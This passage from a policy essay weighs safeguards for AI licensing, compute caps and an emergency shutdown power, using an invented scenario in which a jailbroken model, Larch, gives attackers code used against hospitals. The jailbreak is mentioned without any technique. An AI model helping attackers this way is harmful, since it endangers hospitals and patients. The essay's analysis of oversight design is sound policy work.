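Checks on a permanent licensing system can be set in advance. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision, and written refusals that a company can appeal would answer the Foundation for American Innovation's complaint that nobody knows what approval requires. Rasser proposes a 30-day review before release, which would run largely alongside the company's own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit pre-release review to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn $500 million a year from AI, which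 would spare small firms.

Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would be a mistake here, since a minority could eventually block renewal and end the whole system. Periodic reauthorization by simple majority, which Rasser favors, is enough. The law must also cover what happens when the agency misses a review deadline. Automatic approval would stop officials from stalling a company they dislike, but it would release dangerous models whenever the agency was overworked. Funding therefore matters as much as procedure. The Commerce Department's testing center has had about $30 million in total since 2024, and Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year.

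A compute control applies to everyone above a set threshold of computing power, which makes favoritism less likely. Its main risks are intrusive inspection and an outdated threshold. Legislators should therefore limit what inspectors may see and set an end date for the threshold, so that regulators have to justify each new one. Fast court review matters less, because large training runs last for months. An international cap should not expire automatically, since a government that wanted to escape it could block renewal. The cap also needs a trusted operator, and one run by the United States would start with little goodwill abroad. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

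### Fourteen days in an invented emergency

In an invented example, Congress has passed a shutdown law with these safeguards. Attackers disable the booking systems of two hospitals. A competitor of the AI company Northgate tells the federal testing agency that the attackers got their code by jailbreaking Northgate's model, Larch.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1, morning | The agency shows Northgate the evidence and gives it four hours to answer. Agency staff reproduce the jailbreak. |
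| 1, evening | The agency declares an emergency. The commerce secretary, who has no power to declare one, orders Northgate to block Larch's hacking-related functions for unverified users. Everything else stays on. The public learns the danger, the restriction and the end date, but not the technique. |
| 2 to 3 | Testers try the jailbreak on four rival models. It works on one, which belongs to the company that complained. That company gets the same order. |
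| 4 | The agency confirms its finding in writing within 72 hours. Otherwise both orders would have lapsed. |
| 5 | A judge hears Northgate in closed session. She upholds the restriction but strikes out a clause that kept the company's foreign engineers from working on the fix. |
| 7 | The executive's own authority runs out. Congress extends the orders for up to two months, by 61 to 37 in the Senate and 240 to 185 in the House. |
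| 9 to 11 | Northgate installs a filter. The agency tests it for two days and lifts the order. |
| 13 | The competitor's filter passes, and its order ends too. |
| 14 | The agency publishes its full reasons, the technique and the results for all five models. An inquiry led by the opposition begins, with a report due in a year. |

Because the secretary hears Northgate before acting, the attackers keep their access for most of the first day. If the hospitals had still been under attack, the secretary might have needed to act first and hear the company that night.

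Rasser argues that the agency could meet the 72-hour deadline, though a full evaluation can take months, because it would only be checking one specific claim against tests it already has from before the model's release. The shutdown power therefore depends on routine testing beforehand. If the claim had been false, the orders would have ended on day 4, and the public would have learned that a competitor's complaint was wrong. Companies would then have reason to check their evidence before calling a cabinet secretary.

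The vote on day 7 is the step most likely to fail. If Congress had been too busy or too divided to act, hacking help would have been available again two days before the filter was ready. Legislators could set the first deadline at two weeks, but officials would then go unchecked for longer.

### Accusations no design can prevent

Some opponents will knowingly make false claims because they gain from them, and neither accurate documents nor outside defenders will stop them. A politician could call the Larch order censorship whatever its text said, just as claims about WHO lockdowns continued despite a treaty clause that ruled such lockdowns out. Accurate documents still help people who check, and Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiments suggest that a defense works better when it comes from someone other than the accused institution.

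Other accusations are sincere, and no procedure can resolve them. Some people think no government should be able to switch off software that millions use, and others distrust AI so much that any order short of a ban looks like favoritism towards the industry. The Center for American Progress notes that growing distrust of AI often appears as anger at data centers, and doubts that rules for frontier models alone will end it. If a president has already insulted a company in public, many people will see even a well-founded order against it as revenge.

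Some complaints will also be justified. Officials who act before the facts are clear will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and its developer and customers will lose money. Ackerman proposes full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency. Congress could offer companies the same when testers can't confirm the danger. Companies would still complain, but having to compensate them would give officials a reason to check quickly whether a model is dangerous.
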